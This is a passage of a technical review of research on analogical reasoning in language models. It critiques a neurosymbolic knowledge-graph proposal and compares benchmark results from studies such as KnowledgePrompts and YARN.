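The study most directly comparable to ANALOGICAL's top level is *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026). Its stories come from ARN, a later dataset that drew on ePiC, the collection of proverbs and stories that ANALOGICAL also uses. The researchers kept 872 fluent stories and counted two as analogous if crowd workers had written them for the same proverb. A model received one story and scored 20 others by how closely they paralleled it. The right answers included far analogies, which had little surface resemblance to the first story, and the wrong ones included stories that looked similar but had a different message.

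The main measure was mean average precision, on which a perfect ranking scores 1. For each correct story in a model's ranking, researchers calculate the share of stories down to that point that are correct. They average these shares within each ranking, then average the results across all rankings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.35. Llama put a correct story above an incorrect one 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 89% for GPT-5.2.

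This is strong evidence that ANALOGICAL's metaphor results don't show a limit on language models in general. The task is different, since it matches stories with other stories instead of with proverbs, and ePiC has been public long enough that newer models may have trained on it. But the task requires a model to identify the point two stories share, and both leading models usually did. Those models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so current models can probably score higher than 0.82.

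McGovern and colleagues also compared Llama's answers with what a probe could recover from the model's internal vectors. Both methods scored about 0.35 on the proverb stories. But on a second task, finding parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, the probe scored 0.93 and Llama's answers scored 0.18. The probe may have relied on position, since choosing nearby phrases scored 0.98. Even so, a good or bad result from a model's vectors doesn't guarantee a similar result from its answers.

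Problems that are unlikely to appear in training data better test whether models can reason about something new. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, had people and models map familiar words onto arbitrary symbols. In one problem, *horse* goes with four asterisks, *ant* with six exclamation marks and *chicken* with two exclamation marks. The solver has to work out that *human* goes with two asterisks, because the number of symbols stands for the number of legs and the type of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal. The problem doesn't mention legs or mammals, so the solver has to decide which facts about the animals matter, which is the difficulty that Hofstadter and Mitchell emphasised.

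On problems of this type, the best model matched people in every condition and beat them on the ones that combined several properties, which people found hardest. A second set of problems required using relations between words. If *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c and *circle* with C C, then *oval* should go with c c. The best models again matched people in several conditions, but changing the order of the examples affected the models more than it affected people. The models also had trouble when Musker and colleagues inserted an irrelevant line, such as *pillow* with A P. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models show one way analogical reasoning could arise from general learning, though probably not the way it works in people.

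Research on what happens inside the models also suggests that they have a real but uneven ability to reason by analogy. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) describe models' ability to encode and apply high-level relational concepts as "emerging but limited". When a model solved an analogy, the structures of its internal representations of the two situations tended to align strongly. When it failed, the alignment was often weak or misplaced. In some cases, the researchers could partly help by transplanting internal representations at key points in the text. Comparing how the parts of two situations correspond is much closer to Gentner's account of analogy than measuring the distance between two whole texts.

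## What is the neurosymbolic remedy, and has it been shown to work?

In their essay, Wijesiriwardene and colleagues propose using existing knowledge graphs to help turn each side of an analogy into a small graph, then matching the two graphs. The essay reports no implementation, but later studies tested parts of the idea, with mixed results.

### The case for outside knowledge

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues expect language models alone to fail at pragmatic analogies. They argue that training rarely supplies the necessary knowledge and that larger models are an impractical way to make up for it, whereas knowledge graphs already contain much of it. But in the published essay they call one result "promising", from a story task in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 and 54 students read a story and chose which of two others was more analogous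 to it, only one of which had the same causal structure. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues caution that GPT-3 was less accurate than people, couldn't explain its answers, and retained nothing in the long term.

Sheth and colleagues were right about GPT-3's accuracy. The students clearly outperformed it, and when the stories involved different characters and settings, it didn't choose the right answer significantly more often than the wrong one (p = 0.065). But GPT-4 did better in a preliminary test by Webb and colleagues, and later models have matched people on the same stories.

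The complaint about explanation conflicts with another part of the same paper. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-3 how a doctor could destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding healthy tissue. GPT-3 first suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After being given a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, it proposed aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When prompted, it also explained the analogy, matching the general with the doctor, the army with the rays and the dictator in the fortress with the tumour. This is a pragmatic analogy by the essay's definition. It is also famous, and GPT-3 could identify when and where the original study had appeared, although Webb and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the details.

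Webb and colleagues make the same point about retention. GPT-3 went back to its first answer once the general's story was no longer in the text it could draw on. But the essay's remedy doesn't address this either. The longer version by Wijesiriwardene and colleagues divides analogical reasoning into five steps: finding a source, representing both sides, mapping them, drawing inferences and forming a general schema, but the proposal covers only representation and mapping.

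### From two texts to a shared idea

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues illustrate their method with an analogy between the Trojan horse and a malware attack. The system first extracts triples from both texts. The cybersecurity text might yield *employee, opens, email* and *harmless-looking attachment, contains, malware*. The email triple adds little to the analogy, so the system scores each triple for relevance against a knowledge graph and keeps only the high-scoring ones.

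Oddly, the longer version uses a graph of Greek mythology to score the cybersecurity triples. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues present this as an example of how an analogy's purpose can direct the analysis, and it makes some sense to use the myth to decide which parts of the attack to look for. But a graph of Greek myths is unlikely to mention attachments or malware, and the researchers give no formula for scoring the triples against it.

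The system then adds information that the texts leave out. If a text contains the word "invade", for example, WordNet can add the definition "penetrate or assault, in a harmful or injurious way". Wijesiriwardene and colleagues expect these additions to make the mapping easier by reducing the number of plausible matches. This step produces an analogy concept graph for each side, containing the concepts and relations that matter to the analogy.

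The mapping has three levels:

| Level | Trojan horse | Software attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | citizens of Troy; Trojan horse | employee; harmless-looking attachment |
| Relations | give access; contain | accept; contain |
| Subgraphs | citizens of Troy, give access, Trojan horse | employee, accepts, harmless-looking software |

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues consider the entity level relatively unimportant. Relations are harder to map, because different words can play the same role and the same word can mean different things in the two domains. The order of the relations also matters. The horse has to enter the city before the soldiers climb out, just as the software has to enter the computer before it can do damage.

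At the subgraph level, the system should recognise both rows of the analogy as "naive behaviour". The essay depends heavily on this step but explains it poorly. Accepting the software is naive only because it contains malware and the employee trusts it anyway, so the system would have to combine several triples with some idea of what the employee believes. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues suggest that the hierarchies of concepts in knowledge graphs can help, but they don't show an entry in any graph that leads from the citizens' action to naivety.

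They suggest comparing subgraphs with a graph neural network, which gives each node a vector and then repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. After a few rounds, each vector reflects the node's surroundings, and the network can combine a subgraph's vectors into one. Comparing two subgraphs then takes a single similarity calculation, which is much faster than trying every way of pairing their nodes.

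The essay says that exact matching is hard because graph isomorphism is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is a mistake, because nobody has shown that graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two whole graphs have exactly the same pattern of links, is NP-complete. The longer version lists László Babai's algorithm, which solves it in quasi-polynomial time, only somewhat slower than polynomial time. The NP-complete problem is subgraph isomorphism, which is deciding whether one graph contains a copy of another. The mistake does little harm to the proposal, because the system has to find matching parts within larger graphs, which is the harder problem.

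The main benefit Wijesiriwardene and colleagues promise is explanation. A teacher could show students which triples correspond and what idea they share. A language model can also write an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The graph neural network partly undermines this advantage because it reduces each subgraph to a vector, and the similarity score between two vectors doesn't show which parts match. ANALOGICAL makes the same kind of comparison between whole texts, and it works only if the vectors capture the right relations.

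### Adding knowledge to word analogies

Sheth's group later tested whether added knowledge helps language models solve four-term analogies, the simplest of the essay's four kinds. In *KnowledgePrompts*, Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 15,000 multiple-choice questions. For *oxygen : gas*, for example, a model had to choose *aluminum : metal* over pairs such as *cobra : venom*. Nearly all the questions had five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

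The researchers added three kinds of knowledge to the prompts. Exemplar knowledge was one or five similar questions with their answers. Structured knowledge was paths connecting the two words of each pair in Wikidata, ConceptNet and WordNet, with at most one path from each. Targeted knowledge gave the relation between the two words in the question, such as *type of*, and explained that people solve these problems by identifying that relation and looking for another pair that shares it.

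| Accuracy (%) | Nothing added | One example | Five examples | Graph paths | Targeted knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.7 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 55.3 |
| FlanT5 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 14.6 | 44.3 |
| Zephyr | 29.5 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral | 26.6 | 26.2 | 27.3 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Orca | 24.5 | 23.3 | 14.1 | 18.8 | 24.2 |
| Falcon | 24.2 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 25.0 | 25.4 |
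| GPT-2 | 22.7 | 22.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| CodeT5 | 20.6 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 21.6 |
| CodeParrot | 0.0 | 10.1 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The graph results here are for paths that the researchers chose by similarity of meaning. Choosing paths at random gave similar scores.

Graph paths made seven of the nine models worse, and none of the nine scored best with them. This is evidence against simply giving a model facts from a graph, but other additions also lowered some scores. A single solved example lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score more than the graph paths did. Several scores are far below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models often failed to answer in the required format.

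The graphs should have had an advantage in this test. About 14,000 of the questions came from *ANALOGYKB* (2024), a collection of analogies that Yuan and colleagues drew from ConceptNet and Wikidata. Two of the three graphs were therefore the source of the relations that models had to find. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues acknowledge that some paths may have given a model the exact relation, but they didn't check how often this happened.

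Most of the targeted knowledge came from the same graphs. *ANALOGYKB* supplied the relation for those 14,000 questions, and two researchers identified it by hand for the other 1,000. So the study offers some support for knowledge graphs, since a fact from a graph can help once someone has selected the right fact. But selecting it is a large part of solving the analogy, and new analogies don't come with their relations labelled. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues call targeted knowledge the most expensive of the three kinds and consider it impractical to produce by hand at scale. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the relation, because the same prompts also explained how to solve the problem.

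Even with targeted knowledge, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 45% of the questions wrong. Once the relation in the first pair is known, the model still has to identify which of the other pairs shares it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this correctly for 53% of the questions about who produced something, but only 27% of those about part-whole relations.

Knowledge graphs have been more clearly useful as a source of analogies. In tests on recognising and generating analogies, *ANALOGYKB* improved both small and large language models. But supplying models with ready-made word analogies is different from working out the structure of a new analogy.

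GPT-3.5-Turbo was already old when *KnowledgePrompts* appeared. In *From Prototypical to Relational*, Das and Balke (2025) found that GPT-4 far exceeded human accuracy on the 374 SAT questions without any added knowledge. They then created 1,210 harder questions in which every option was defensible. Adding knowledge to the prompts helped, but the models were still poor at choosing the pair with the best-matching relations.

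It's hard to know how serious this weakness is. In one example, the question pair is *Washington : United States*. *Seoul : South Korea* is the better match by Das and Balke's measure of shared relations, but GPT-4.1 chose *Ottawa : Canada*. GPT-4.1's answer seems at least as good, because Ottawa, like Washington, is not its country's largest city, whereas Seoul is.

Wijesiriwardene's dissertation extends the work to longer texts. Existing datasets were too clean, so Wijesiriwardene developed a way to generate realistic long analogies and used them to test leading language models. The dissertation also explores graph neural networks as a complementary way to evaluate analogies, a more modest role than they have in the essay. In a separate study of analogies written by biochemistry students, both hand-designed features and language-model embeddings helped distinguish strong analogies from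 weak ones.

Wijesiriwardene concludes that adding knowledge is essential for both proportional and long-text analogies. The evidence on proportional analogies doesn't support a claim that strong. Two of the nine models in *KnowledgePrompts* did best with nothing added, and GPT-4 did well on the SAT questions unaided.

### Mapping whole stories

YARN, a system from another group, comes closer to what the essay proposed. It uses a language model to analyse the stories and a separate program to map them (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*).

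The language model first splits each story into events. In one story, Johnny has too many projects, works hard to finish them and is offered a raise. The model then describes each event more generally. It describes "Johnny had too many projects" as "tasks workload", which removes the personal details, and as "struggle", which marks the situation as bad for the main character. The model also assigns each event to a part of the story, such as the challenge or the conclusion, and sums up each part in a phrase.

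The mapping program takes two events from one story, a and b, and two from another, c and d. In the simplest version, it computes

score = ½ × [cos(a, c) + cos(b, d)]

where cos is the cosine similarity between the vectors for two events or their general descriptions. Starting from a high-scoring match, the program adds others as long as no event ends up with more than one partner. It then adds up the scores, and YARN chooses the story with the highest total.

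Khojasteh and colleagues tested YARN with two language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters. They used 360 questions about very short stories from STORYANALOGY and 1,096 about the longer proverb stories in ARN. The table shows the best result for each approach, with the ARN questions split by whether the correct answer was a near or a far analogy.

| Accuracy (%) | Short stories | Near analogies | Far analogies |
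|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 41 | 79 | 52 |
| Qwen with mapping only | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen with mapping and general descriptions | 46 | 69 | 47 |
| Llama alone | 28 | 76 | 42 |
| Llama with mapping only | 16 | 66 | 20 |
| Llama with mapping and general descriptions | 45 | 73 | 46 |
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |

The general descriptions made a large difference to the mapping on short stories and far analogies. With them, YARN beat both language models on short stories but lost to both on near analogies. On far analogies it beat only Llama, and it still scored below chance with both models.

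Even these gains depend on how the researchers prompted the models when testing them alone. In the main comparison, each model had to match lists of events across stories. When the researchers instead gave the models the stories themselves and asked for the underlying message, Qwen scored 44% on short stories and 88% on near analogies. Llama scored 50% on far analogies, compared with 46% for YARN. Khojasteh and colleagues fairly argue that finding a story's message isn't the same as mapping its structure. But a test of whether the mapping program helps a model reach the right answer should compare it with the best way of using the model alone.

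YARN did better on the hardest proverb stories when the language model summed up each whole story in a single phrase. With Qwen, this was the first version to beat guessing in all four of ARN's combinations of near and far options. But with only one phrase per story, there was no structure to map, so the program just compared the two phrases.

These results support the essay's view that abstraction is important, as in the step from the Trojan horse to "naive behaviour", but not its view that the abstractions have to come from a knowledge graph. In YARN, they come from the language model, which Sheth and colleagues expect to be bad at producing them. Sheth and colleagues also assume that people have already recorded the necessary knowledge in most domains, though Khojasteh and colleagues decided against using FrameNet, a hand-built catalogue of situation types, partly because it covers too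 few of the events found in stories.

But the language model's abstractions were often poor. It described "Lily told a joke" as "message speech", which misses that the joke's purpose in the story is to get through a difficult situation. A knowledge graph might help with such cases, but YARN doesn't include one. Larger models might also produce better descriptions, although they already do well on ARN's stories without a separate mapping program.

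In a preliminary experiment, Khojasteh and colleagues tried a method closer to the essay's graph matching. They converted each story into a graph of who did what to whom and measured how many changes it would take to turn one graph into another. The method scored about 60% on the short stories, well above YARN's 46%, but did worse on the proverb stories. They suspect it was mostly detecting similar grammar. In one question, for example, the source begins "The judge made a sentence for the crime" and the correct answer begins "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease".

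A system like the one the essay proposes would also need a reliable way to turn texts into graphs. In *Analogy2kg*, Combs, Champagne and colleagues (2026) developed an automatic method that doesn't require a large language model. On two collections of long-text analogies, it preserved the analogies' structure better than three methods that do use one. But it builds its graphs from the texts alone, so it doesn't supply the outside knowledge essential to the essay's proposal. Combs and colleagues also didn't test whether a system could use the graphs to solve analogies.
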